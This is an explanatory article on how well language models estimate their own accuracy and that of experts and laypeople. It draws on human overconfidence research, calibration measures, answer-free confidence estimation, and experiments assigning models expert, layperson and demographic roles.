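# Can language models judge their own expertise and that of experts and laypeople?

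## What does it mean to place oneself among experts and laypeople?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, so it can answer questions in ordinary language. It can also estimate how well it would answer them. For example, someone can show it ten multiple-choice physics questions and ask how many it would get right, how many a physics expert would get right, and how many a layperson (someone with no training in physics) would get right. The model returns three numbers between 0 and 10. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) put requests like this to models released in 2023 and 2024. If these estimates are roughly right, they can help people choose between relying on a model and asking a specialist.

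Words such as "expects" and "confident", when applied to a model, refer to the numbers it outputs. Whether producing those numbers involves any self-knowledge is a separate, harder question.

### One's own score, another's score, and the gap between them

A person or model asked to compare itself with experts and laypeople has to judge its own score, somebody else's score, and the difference between the two. Placing oneself means judging the difference. A person or model can judge the difference correctly while getting both scores wrong, and vice versa, so it helps to name the errors separately.

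The names come from research on people. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, complained that psychologists had used one word, overconfidence, for errors that behave quite differently. Overestimation is expecting a higher score than one gets:

overestimation = E[own] − own score

E[own] is the score a person expects. If she gives a probability for each possible score, it is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. Overplacement is rating oneself higher relative to others than the true scores justify:

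overplacement = (E[own] − E[other]) − (own score − other's score)

The second bracket matters because people can differ in actual ability. A physicist who expects to beat a layperson by six questions on a physics test, and does, has not overplaced herself. Rearranging the terms also shows that overplacement equals one's overestimation of oneself minus one's overestimation of the other person, so someone who overestimates everybody by the same amount still places herself correctly.

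Suppose a model predicts scores of 8 for itself, 9 for an expert and 4 for a layperson, and the true scores are 6, 7 and 3. The model overestimates its own score by 2. It places itself correctly relative to the expert, because it predicted that it would trail by one question and it does. It overplaces itself by 1 relative to the layperson, because it predicted a lead of 4 but has a lead of 3.

Moore and Healy's remaining category, overprecision, is being too certain that one's estimate is accurate. For example, people may say they are 90 percent certain that their ranges contain the true value when fewer than half of the ranges do.

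### Moore and Healy's quizzes

Most earlier studies had measured only one of these errors at a time, but Moore and Healy measured all of them on the same task. They had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz in each of six topics (science, movies, history, sports, geography and music).

In each round, before seeing the quiz, participants spread 100 percentage points over the eleven possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly selected earlier participant. After taking the quiz, but before learning any results, they made both estimates again. They then saw the correct answers, graded themselves and estimated the other person's score a third time. At the end of the round, they learned that person's actual score.

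Participants could earn up to $25 in a round by doing well relative to others, and up to $2 for each set of predictions. The rule for predictions paid the most, on average, to people who reported what they really believed. A set of predictions earned the full $2 if the participant put all her points on the score she then got, and nothing if she put them all on a wrong score.

The choice of a single random participant as the other person was also deliberate, because "an expert" or "a student at this university" can mean either the average member of the group or one member drawn from it. The expected score is the same either way, but individual scores vary far more than averages do. A respondent who spreads probabilities widely may be uncertain about the group or just aware that its members differ.

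The estimates that participants made after each quiz, before they saw the answers, came out as follows.

| Quiz | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

People overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Placement went the other way, with people placing themselves too low relative to others on hard quizzes and too high on easy ones. On the hard quizzes, participants got fewer than one question in ten right on average, but believed they had got one and a half right and that the stranger had got nearly three. The figure for the stranger assumes that strangers and participants had the same average score. Across the 18 quizzes,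 overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. Whether people are overconfident therefore depends on the measure and the difficulty of the quiz, even within one group.

Overplacement on the hard quizzes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.39 questions, larger than the average effect. A mean score of 0.71 also leaves almost no room for underestimation, so the bottom of the scale may account for part of the hard-quiz result, although Moore and Healy argue that their explanation also covers quantities with no floor or ceiling. The errors did not decline steadily over 18 rounds of practice with full feedback.

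### Why estimates of others miss by more

Before the quizzes, participants on average expected the same score, 5.36, for themselves and for the other person. Moore and Healy's explanation begins with this prior expectation. After a quiz, a person has a rough sense of how she did and a rougher one of how anybody else did. If she sensibly discounts rough evidence, her estimate falls between her prior and what the evidence suggests, and the rougher the evidence, the closer she stays to her prior. Her estimate of herself therefore moves part of the way from the prior to the truth, and her estimate of others moves less far.

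In the formal version a person's score is the sum of two parts: S, the average score on the quiz, which reflects how easy it is, and L, her own luck or skill relative to others. After the quiz she has a noisy impression y of her score. Her estimate is then

estimate = w × prior + (1 − w) × y

with a different weight w for herself and for others. Write v_S for her initial uncertainty about the ease of the quiz, v_L for how much people differ from one another, and v_E for the noise in her impression, all as variances. With normal distributions the weight on the prior is v_E / (v_S + v_L + v_E) for her own score and (v_L + v_E) / (v_S + v_L + v_E) for another's. The second weight is larger because her impression of her own performance reflects her own luck and skill as well as the quiz, and only the quiz is common to both people. (The article prints the larger weight in its formula for one's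 own score. That looks like a slip, since with a noiseless impression the pull on one's own estimate ought to vanish. The prediction needs only that the pull be stronger for others.)

Suppose the prior is 5 for everyone and has a weight of 3/8 in estimates of oneself and 5/8 in estimates of others. On an easy quiz everyone scores 9. A participant with an accurate impression of her own score estimates 3/8 × 5 + 5/8 × 9 = 7.5 for herself and 5/8 × 5 + 3/8 × 9 = 6.5 for others. She underestimates herself by 1.5 and, since everyone scored the same, overplaces herself by 1. On a hard quiz everyone scores 1, and the same weights give 2.5 for herself and 3.5 for others. She now overestimates herself by 1.5 and underplaces herself by 1, without vanity or modesty playing a part on either quiz.

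The data fit this reasonably well. Moore and Healy predicted participants' after-quiz estimates from several quantities at once. When participants estimated their own score, each extra point of actual score went with an increase of 0.86 points in the estimate, and each extra point of prior expectation with only 0.08. When they estimated another person's score, the coefficients were 0.28 for prior expectation, 0.31 for the participant's own score and 0.35 for the ease of the quiz. Participants judged strangers partly from their own scores and partly from their prior expectations.

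Moore and Healy call their data illustrative and do not claim that their theory explains every case. It does not account for motives, such as a wish to look good, or explain why people tend to make larger placement errors when asked directly whether they are better than others than when they score themselves and others separately. Underplacement on hard tasks may also depend on the method. In a 2005 experiment by Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini, groups voted on whether a vocabulary test or a die roll should decide who got a bonus. When the test was hard and the money real, most people preferred the die, which suggested that they expected to finish in the lower half. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online, and nearly three quarters of his participants preferred the test. Some said they chose it because they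 liked having control, so such votes do not cleanly measure either overplacement or underplacement.

Moore and Healy's participants had no reason to expect a random fellow participant to do better or worse than they would, and the measured priors were in fact equal. But people expect experts to do better than laypeople. If an estimator, human or machine, assumes that experts get most things right and has little evidence about how they do on these particular questions, its estimate for experts will stay high even when real experts get the questions wrong. Likewise, its estimate for laypeople would stay low on questions that most people can answer. An estimate of how either group would do on ten questions can therefore mostly reflect what the estimator associates with the word "expert" or "layperson", rather than a judgement about the questions.

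### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Unlike the hard-easy effect, which concerns differences between tasks, the Dunning-Kruger effect concerns differences between people on the same task. Those who do worst overestimate themselves most. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, tested people on humour, grammar and logic. Participants in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to a "dual burden", in which people who lack the skill to answer well also lack the skill to notice that they have answered badly.

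Researchers still disagree about how much of this is a statistical artefact. Error is measured as the self-estimate minus the score, so a low score automatically raises the error. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, illustrate the problem with an earlier survey of 2,043 hospital visitors. On a quiz about Covid-19, the bottom quarter got around 35 percent right and the top quarter around 55 percent, but people at every level rated their knowledge at close to 7 out of 10. By this measure, the weakest group looks overconfident by 35 points and the strongest by 15, even though the ratings were unrelated to knowledge in either group. When asked about each answer separately, the weakest group was considerably less certain than the strongest.

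In an earlier experiment, reported in *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) collected confidence ratings after every puzzle in a reasoning task and obtained 151 valid data sets. Poor performers were again less confident than good ones, and they used the information they had about their own answers no less efficiently. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) defend part of the original claim in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. In their model, either prior beliefs or a weaker response to evidence among low performers can produce the pattern, and they find support for the weaker response.

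The artefact matters for language models because they can easily give the same estimate every time. A model that answered "7" for every set of ten questions would overestimate its score on hard sets and underestimate it on easy ones. It would seem to share the human hard-easy effect without having distinguished one set from another. An estimate that rises and falls with the score is better evidence of self-knowledge.

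### Calibration

Confidence can also refer to a single answer instead of a count out of ten. The usual standard is then calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence.

The common summary of departures from this standard is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving each group weight in proportion to its size:

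ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th group, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the group's answers that are right, and conf is their average confidence. The sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 90 percent confidence in 60 of them and gets 42 of those right (70 percent). It states 60 percent confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 right (65 percent). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

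The example also shows some weaknesses of ECE. The model was overconfident in the large group and underconfident in the small one, but ECE ignores the direction of the error. Across all 100 answers, average confidence was 78 percent and accuracy was 68 percent, an overestimation of 10 points. If the researcher had put all the answers into one group, the ECE would also have been 10, even though the answers were the same. Xu and colleagues list this sensitivity to grouping among the limits of their study. And a model that gave every answer a confidence of 68 percent would have had an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not have shown which answers to trust.

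### Getting an estimate out of a model

Moore and Healy gave their participants eleven sliders. With a language model, the simplest method is to have it write its confidence as a number, usually together with its answer. Researchers can also ask for several best guesses with a probability for each or, closer to the human experiment, have the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right.

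The last of these, a count over ten questions, avoids a difficulty that Moore and Healy found in the human literature. When someone chooses between two answers and says how sure she is, being too sure of the answer is the same thing as overestimating her performance, so no analysis can separate them. With a count, the two can differ, because she can be very sure that her score is low.

Researchers can also estimate confidence from the model's own probabilities. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every candidate before choosing the next one. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a measure of confidence. Companies do not always give users access to these probabilities. Researchers can work without them by repeated sampling, in which they ask the same question several times, with some randomness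 in the output, and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. Xu and colleagues drew three answers per question.

Both methods measure how firmly the model holds its own answers. Neither estimates how many questions a human expert would get right, so researchers have to rely on the model's stated estimate for that.

Xu and colleagues added a procedure called answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE). The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering them. It answers them in response to a separate prompt. Moore and Healy's participants estimated their own scores before seeing any of the quiz and again after taking it, whereas the model estimates its score after reading the questions but before answering them. Comparing AFCE estimates with the participants' after-quiz estimates therefore means comparing predictions with judgments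 of past performance.

A researcher can describe someone in the third person and ask the model how well that person would do. Xu and colleagues introduce someone called "A", give A's level of expertise in the subject, and ask how many of the ten questions A can answer correctly. With a role prompt, the researcher instead tells the model to take the test as a certain kind of person, for instance by opening with "You are a" followed by "layman" or "expert".

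Role-played accuracy is the score a model gets when it is told to answer as a member of a group. Group accuracy is the measured score of real people in that group, such as physicists or members of the public who took the same test. Moore and Healy's formula for overplacement uses "the other's score", which in their laboratory could only mean the score of another participant whose quiz they had marked. With a model, a researcher can put either figure into the formula. Role-played accuracy is much easier to obtain, but it is still the model's score, and a model told to be a layperson may still answer as well as it did before.

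## What do models predict for an expert, a layperson and themselves?

Xu and colleagues asked three language models to estimate how many of ten science questions an expert, a layperson and the model itself could answer. The models gave the highest estimates for the expert and the lowest for the layperson. But when the researchers told the same models to answer the questions as an expert or as a layperson, the models' scores hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the estimates depend more on the label than on performance. This conclusion fairly describes how the models responded to the labels, but no experts or laypeople took the test, so the study cannot show that the estimates were wrong about people.

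### The models and the questions

The main results cover Meta's Llama-3-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which all came out between February and May 2024. "70B" means that the model has 70 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts. An appendix adds Google's Gemma2-9B, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B and two more Llama models, with 8 and 90 billion parameters.

All the main questions are multiple choice and cover physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions come from MMLU, a widely used test that spans 57 subjects. The expert questions come from GPQA, whose writers had a PhD or were working towards one. One high-school question asks which of four statements about heating a gas in a rigid container is not true. One GPQA question gives the beam energy needed to create a particle and asks for the particle's mass.

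These levels describe schooling and only loosely match how difficult the questions were for the models. GPT-4o got about 95 percent of the college biology questions right but only 73 percent of the high-school physics questions. Biology was the easiest subject for all three models at every level.

Xu and colleagues put ten questions in each prompt to stay close to Moore and Healy's quizzes, but they could not obtain the original questions, which limits comparisons with the human data. Blind guessing on ten four-option questions gets 2.5 right on average, whereas Moore and Healy's participants averaged 0.71 on the hard quizzes.

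The samples are also small. Each combination of subject and level has between 100 and 340 questions, which makes at most 34 sets of ten, and only ten sets for GPQA biology. The model makes one estimate per set, so a difference of a few points between two methods may be noise.

### Estimating before answering

In answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE), the model estimates its score in one prompt and answers the questions in another. Xu and colleagues gave it ten questions at a time, all from one subject and level, and asked it to estimate its score from 0 to 10, so an estimate of 7 counts as 70 percent confidence. They compared these estimates with the actual scores to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). Both prompts forbade explanations, so the models could not write out any working in either.

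The paper compares AFCE with five other methods: confidence stated with a single answer, several best guesses with a probability for each (the "top-k" prompt), the model's estimate of how many of ten questions it got right after answering them (the quiz prompt), agreement among three sampled answers, and the probability of the answer's first token. It reports token probability only for Llama-3-70B.

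The quiz prompt is the fairest comparison with AFCE because in both, the model gives a count over the same ten questions. The main difference is whether the model also answers the questions in the same prompt.

The table below gives the average ECE for each method (lower is better), calculated from the nine figures that Xu and colleagues report for each combination of subject and level.

| Method | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
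|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with confidence | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Top-k guesses | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Three sampled answers | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Token probability | 16.7 | – | – |
| Quiz prompt | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| AFCE | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

The Claude 3 and GPT-4o columns of this table differ from the averages in the paper, which swaps the two models' figures. As a result, Xu and colleagues report that AFCE cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4 percent compared with the one-answer prompt. That was Claude 3's reduction, from 33.2 to 13.8. GPT-4o's average fell from 23.2 to 13.2, or about 43 percent. The version published in the proceedings of ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference, has the same error as the preprint. Two of the paper's averages for Llama-3-70B are also slightly off. With the corrected figures, AFCE still has the lowest average for all three models.

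### Where the improvement comes from

AFCE helped most on the hardest questions. Using AFCE instead of the one-answer prompt lowered average ECE on GPQA from 42.5 to 16.8 for Llama-3-70B, from 49.1 to 16.1 for Claude 3, and from 37.3 to 15.7 for GPT-4o. AFCE had the lowest ECE of any method for all three models in every GPQA subject.

The paper's tables list average estimates alongside scores for only one of the three models, GPT-4o. All figures below are percentages, so an estimate of 57.8 means 5.8 out of ten questions. Overestimation is the average estimate minus the accuracy measured with the same method.

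| Questions | Accuracy (AFCE) | AFCE estimate | Overestimation (AFCE) | Quiz estimate | Overestimation (quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 94.5 | 99.4 | 4.9 | 99.7 | 4.9 |
| High-school chemistry | 81.5 | 89.0 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 12.0 |
| High-school physics | 73.3 | 88.0 | 14.7 | 86.7 | 12.7 |
| College biology | 95.0 | 97.1 | 2.1 | 97.1 | 2.1 |
| College chemistry | 57.0 | 78.0 | 21.0 | 82.0 | 24.0 |
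| College physics | 71.0 | 88.0 | 17.0 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| GPQA biology | 65.7 | 72.9 | 7.2 | 80.0 | 21.4 |
| GPQA chemistry | 37.8 | 51.1 | 13.3 | 69.4 | 30.5 |
| GPQA physics | 41.1 | 57.8 | 16.7 | 70.6 | 30.0 |

When GPT-4o estimated first, its predictions fell by 7 to 18 points on GPQA and stayed almost the same elsewhere. A straight line fitted to the nine pairs of accuracy and estimate rises by about 0.5 points per point of accuracy with the quiz prompt, and by about 0.8 with AFCE. A slope of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly with the scores. Participants' average estimates in Moore and Healy's study rose by about 0.9 questions for every extra question they got right between the hard and easy quizzes, though they made those estimates after taking the quiz. GPT-4o was therefore a little less sensitive to difficulty than people, as Xu and colleagues also found.

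However, GPT-4o showed only half of the hard-easy effect. It overestimated itself least on the easiest questions but did not underestimate itself on any of them.

The other two models did underestimate themselves. Llama-3-70B answered 90 percent of the college biology questions correctly. Its ECE was 1.4 when it gave its confidence along with each answer, but 17.1 with AFCE. A model that is right 90 percent of the time can overestimate itself by at most 10 points on average, so at least 7 of those 17 points come from underestimation. Claude 3's ECE on the same questions rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AFCE may make models underconfident on easier tasks.

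AFCE may therefore work differently in different models. If a model gives much the same estimate however hard the questions are, a method that lowers its estimates will improve its calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones, even if the model judges difficulty no better than before. Xu and colleagues describe the estimates of Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 as fairly flat, and the results on easy biology questions fit this explanation. GPT-4o lowered its estimates mainly where it did badly, which is better evidence that it distinguished hard questions from easy ones.

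The appendix contains the clearest case of a fixed estimate. With AFCE, Llama-3.2-90B gave an average estimate of exactly 80.0 percent in seven of the nine combinations of subject and level, while its accuracy in those seven ranged from 33.3 to 95.0 percent. It underestimated itself by 15 points on college biology and overestimated itself by nearly 47 on GPQA chemistry. This hard-easy effect results from answering "8" almost regardless of the questions. On hard questions, the top-k prompt worked better for this model than AFCE, with an average ECE of 29 against 38.

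The three smaller models in the appendix overestimated themselves at every level. An earlier abstract about AFCE, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, also reports consistent overconfidence in small models, but it reports the hard-easy effect in larger ones. GPT-4o is an exception among the larger models, since it overestimated itself throughout.

### How robust is AFCE?

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for GPT-4o with the questions in random order and with five questions per prompt. Random order left the average ECE for AFCE at about 13. With five questions per prompt, it rose to about 17, and the average for the quiz prompt rose from about 18 to 23. AFCE kept its advantage. Xu and colleagues saw no substantial difference from either change, but the number of questions per prompt seems to matter more than they suggest.

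They also tried AFCE on factual questions without answer options, using 100 from each of two collections. On the easier one, NaturalQuestions-open, GPT-4o got 74 percent right, and every method's average estimate was between 75 and 78 percent. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 36 percent right with both the quiz prompt and AFCE, but it estimated 78 percent with the quiz prompt and 25 percent with AFCE. If those figures are correct, AFCE turned a large overestimate into an underestimate on a hard test, the opposite of the hard-easy effect.

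Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 6.0 for that last result, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 11 points here. At least one of the three figures must be wrong. Even an ECE of 11 would be far better than the quiz prompt's 42.

It is also not obvious why a model should estimate its score better before answering than afterwards. *CALIBER* (2026), which deals with models that write out their reasoning, states the difference in terms of what information the estimate can use. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, ŷ its answer, and c a variable that equals 1 if the answer is right. The two kinds of confidence are then

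before answering: P(c = 1 | x)

after answering: P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

Before answering, a model can estimate only whether it is able to solve the question, while afterwards it can estimate whether its particular answer is right, with that answer as extra information. If a model used its information well, having more would not make its estimates worse. The advantage of AFCE over the quiz prompt therefore suggests that answering raised these models' estimates, regardless of what information it gave them about their answers.

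Xu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. Producing facts may take up so much of the model's processing that it falls back on a standard confidence level, or answering may lead the model to "overthink" and become overconfident.

### Predictions for an expert and a layperson

Xu and colleagues then used AFCE to compare the models' estimates for themselves with those for an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. In the body of the paper, they describe telling the model to adopt each role, answer the questions and estimate its confidence, but the prompts in the appendix differ slightly from this description.

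The researchers measured accuracy with a role prompt, but got the estimate by asking a third-person question about "A", an expert or a layperson in the subject. They never asked the model how well it would do while playing the expert.

The accuracy is therefore that of the model in a role, while the estimate is for a hypothetical other person. Xu and colleagues write that expert roles can easily manipulate models into inflated confidence. If they ran the prompts in the appendix, the results do not support this, because a model that gives a high estimate for the hypothetical person may be no more confident in its own answers.

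All three main models gave estimates for the expert that were higher than the scores they got when playing that role. Their estimates for themselves were also too high, but by less, and their estimates for the layperson were too low. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed about the same across the roles, so nearly all the variation came from the estimates.

### What the "Overplacement Score" measures

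To summarise these results, Xu and colleagues calculate what they call an Overplacement Score. It is the overestimation of the other person minus the overestimation of oneself, so a clearer name is the other-minus-self score:

other-minus-self score = (E[other] − other's score) − (E[own] − own score)

Moore and Healy's overplacement, with each estimate grouped with the score it predicts, is the same difference taken the other way round:

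overplacement = (E[own] − own score) − (E[other] − other's score)

The other-minus-self score is therefore overplacement with the sign reversed. Xu and colleagues use "overplacement" towards the expert to mean that the models overestimated the expert more than they did themselves. In Moore and Healy's sense, the models placed themselves too low relative to the expert. "Underplacement" towards the layperson means that the models placed themselves too high relative to that person.

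The other person's score in this formula is the model's own role-played accuracy, and this has a larger effect than the change of sign. If the model does equally well in and out of the role, the two scores cancel:

other-minus-self score = E[other] − E[own]

All that remains is the difference between two of the model's own estimates.

GPT-4o's results on GPQA physics show how this works. It estimated 5.8 out of ten for itself and got 4.1. Xu and colleagues' tables do not list its estimates for other people, so suppose that it predicted 9 for an expert and 3 for a layperson (both numbers are invented), and that it still got 4.1 in each role. Then

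expert: (9 − 4.1) − (5.8 − 4.1) = +3.2

layperson: (3 − 4.1) − (5.8 − 4.1) = −2.8

These two scores are 9 − 5.8 and 3 − 5.8, so the 4.1 does not affect them.

Even perfect predictions can produce a large other-minus-self score. Suppose real physics experts would average 7 on these questions (again an invented number), and a model correctly predicted 7 for them and 4.1 for itself. Its score would be +2.9, which Xu and colleagues would call overplacement towards the expert.

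The results could be quite different if the formula used real people's scores. If experts averaged 7 and laypeople averaged 2.5 by guessing, the invented estimates of 9 and 3 would give +0.3 for the expert and −1.2 for the layperson. GPT-4o would then have placed itself almost correctly relative to experts and overplaced itself by 1.2 questions relative to laypeople.

Role-played accuracy is still useful for some purposes. Some social scientists use models in assigned roles as stand-ins for human participants, and Xu and colleagues warn that the mismatch between estimates and accuracy could cause problems for these researchers. If a model predicts that a layperson will get three questions right and then gets seven right while playing a layperson, one of the two results is a poor guide to laypeople. The prediction may be quite accurate and the role-play wrong, but the other-minus-self score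 cannot distinguish this from the reverse.

### The randomly chosen person

The models differed more on the randomly chosen person, who most resembles the stranger in Moore and Healy's experiment. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o had clearly negative scores, so they rated this person well below themselves. Claude 3's score was close to zero, which Xu and colleagues describe as better calibration.

Because role-played accuracy was roughly constant, a score near zero means that Claude 3 predicted about as many right answers for a randomly chosen person as for itself. How good that prediction was depends on the questions. Claude 3 got only 27 percent right on GPQA physics, which is close to guessing, so a random member of the public might well have matched it. But it got 89 percent right on college biology, and few people without training would do so well. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o predicted lower accuracy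 for the random person, which may have been closer to the truth even though their scores look more biased.

Read literally, the prompt in the appendix would introduce A as a randomly chosen person "in" physics, which could mean someone picked from among physicists. In the caption to Figure 1 of the conference version, Xu and colleagues instead refer to an "average person" in the prompt. A model could associate rather different levels of ability with these descriptions, so the wording adds some uncertainty.

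According to the same caption, GPT-4o's underplacement problems are much worse than those of humans. "Underplacement" again means rating other people too low, which Moore and Healy would call overplacement of oneself. Their participants were judging fellow participants, but GPT-4o had no reason to expect a random person to match it on college science questions, so a difference between its two estimates is not necessarily a mistake.

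### Roles defined by race, gender and age

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues gave the models roles defined by race (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic), gender (male, female or non-binary) and one of four age bands from 18–24 to 55 and over. This time both prompts address the model as "you" and assign it a role, such as an Asian woman aged 25 to 39. The model then either answers ten questions or estimates how many it can answer. Unlike the expertise test, this measures how a role changes the model's estimate for itself.

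Subtracting accuracy from confidence for each role shows that Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 underestimated their accuracy in every demographic role. GPT-4o's estimates were closer to its accuracy and differed little between groups. Each model's accuracy varied little with the role, so the gap between confidence and accuracy differed between roles mostly because the estimates did.

Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 gave lower confidence for female roles than for male or non-binary ones. They also gave lower confidence for people aged 18 to 24 and for those 55 and over than for the two age bands in between.

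Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about how racial roles affect models' confidence, so the direction of the effect is unclear. In the introduction, they write that models are more confident in an Asian role than in those of other races. In the results, they report that Llama-3-70B underestimated itself more in the Asian role, and that Claude 3 did so in both the White and Asian roles. In the conclusion, they list the Asian role among those that make most models underconfident. Higher accuracy in the Asian role could explain how a model was both more confident and further below its true score, but they report that accuracy barely changed.

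The general drop in confidence is also hard to interpret. Every prompt names a race, a gender and an age band, so the experiment cannot show whether these details lowered the estimates or whether telling the model it was a person was enough. In the appendix, Gemma2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B had higher confidence relative to accuracy in all the demographic categories. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of greater bias, but a model could be equally overconfident in every role without treating any group differently. Measuring bias between groups requires comparing their gaps between confidence and accuracy.

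### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the expertise test on models released in 2025 or 2026. In more recent work, researchers have mainly asked models about their own answers.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent. In a task designed to vary only in difficulty, models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2 percent but the true probability was 9.6 percent. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability 92.0 percent. The models thus showed the full hard-easy effect,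 overestimating their accuracy on the hard version and underestimating it on the easy one.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues calculated how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value near 1 means that confidence hardly changed as difficulty rose, and a value near 0 means that confidence fell by as much as difficulty rose. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six, including 0.60 for GPT-4o. The flat estimates that Xu and colleagues found in 2024 models may therefore be less typical of newer ones. However, each question included the permitted margin of error, so a model could estimate the difficulty from the question alone, without any information about its own abilities.

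*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a procedure close to AFCE, with one problem at a time. Models are first instructed to estimate the probability that they could solve the problem, without solving it. They then receive the problem again and answer it. The models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both much newer than those Xu and colleagues tested, but each model estimates only its own chance of success. Michael and colleagues did not test overplacement either, and suggest that future research separate the different forms of overconfidence in language models.

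## Do models answer differently when told to be an expert or a layperson?

In Xu and colleagues' study, models scored about the same whichever role they played. A model's accuracy in a role can be used to estimate a real person's accuracy only if the role prompt changes which questions the model gets right. If the prompt changes only the model's claims, a model playing a layperson may claim to know no physics but still answer physics questions as well as it would without the prompt. Matching laypeople's average score would not be enough either, because the model could get different questions wrong.

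Most researchers who have tested role prompts, or "personas", wanted to know whether expert roles make models more accurate. On questions with a correct answer, the effects are mostly small, and accuracy sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Models told to play someone who knows less have usually still answered far better than such a person would.

### What a role does to accuracy

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reviewed 21 earlier papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI's models, and some never compared using a role with using none. The researchers then tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks. The tasks include 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), seven kinds of mathematics problem and several reasoning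 puzzles.

Each model answered the questions without a role and in several kinds of role. Some roles were experts in the subject of the task. Some were experts that a model chose to suit each question, at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation. Other roles were experts in unrelated fields, people with one of six levels of education, from none to graduate school, and people with an irrelevant detail (one of 12 names or six favourite colours).

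Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that an expert role should at least do no harm, which they check with a simple difference:

expertise advantage = accuracy as an expert − accuracy without a role

Assigning an expert role improved performance or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37 percent of tasks and getting worse on none as a moderately specialised expert. But Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 percent of tasks as a highly specialised expert, twice as many as it improved on. Across all models and tasks, the two more specialised kinds of expert produced significant gains, while general experts did not. Some of these gains may not come from the role, because "an expert in the properties of the ceiling function" also indicates which mathematics to use. A prompt that named the topic without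 assigning a role would separate the two effects.

Names and colours are irrelevant to the tasks, but they significantly affected accuracy on 14 to 59 percent of them, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst result among the 12 names or six colours, which would tend to fall below the no-role score by chance even if these details had no effect. However, a regression comparing types of role also found significant drops for irrelevant details. A change in score under a role prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has taken on the role's expertise.

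To test whether accuracy followed the stated level of expertise, the researchers ranked the roles by expected and by actual accuracy and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If the more educated role scores higher in 12 pairs and lower in three, τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A τ of 1 means the more educated role scores higher in every pair, however small the differences are.

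The largest Llama and Gemma models often did better when told they had more education, with a significant positive τ on 51 to 88 percent of tasks. The smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. Models told to be experts in the right field, a related field or an unrelated field usually did about equally well, and the degree of specialisation made no significant difference on 74 to 88 percent of tasks. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) had earlier reported the same ordering by education on MMLU, averaged across models.

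Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models became only slightly more accurate when told to play a more educated person. In their regressions, each step up in education raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across all nine models, so the five steps from no education to graduate school would add about 3.5 points. Real people with such different schooling would presumably differ far more on these questions. The effect could be larger in some models than the average suggests.

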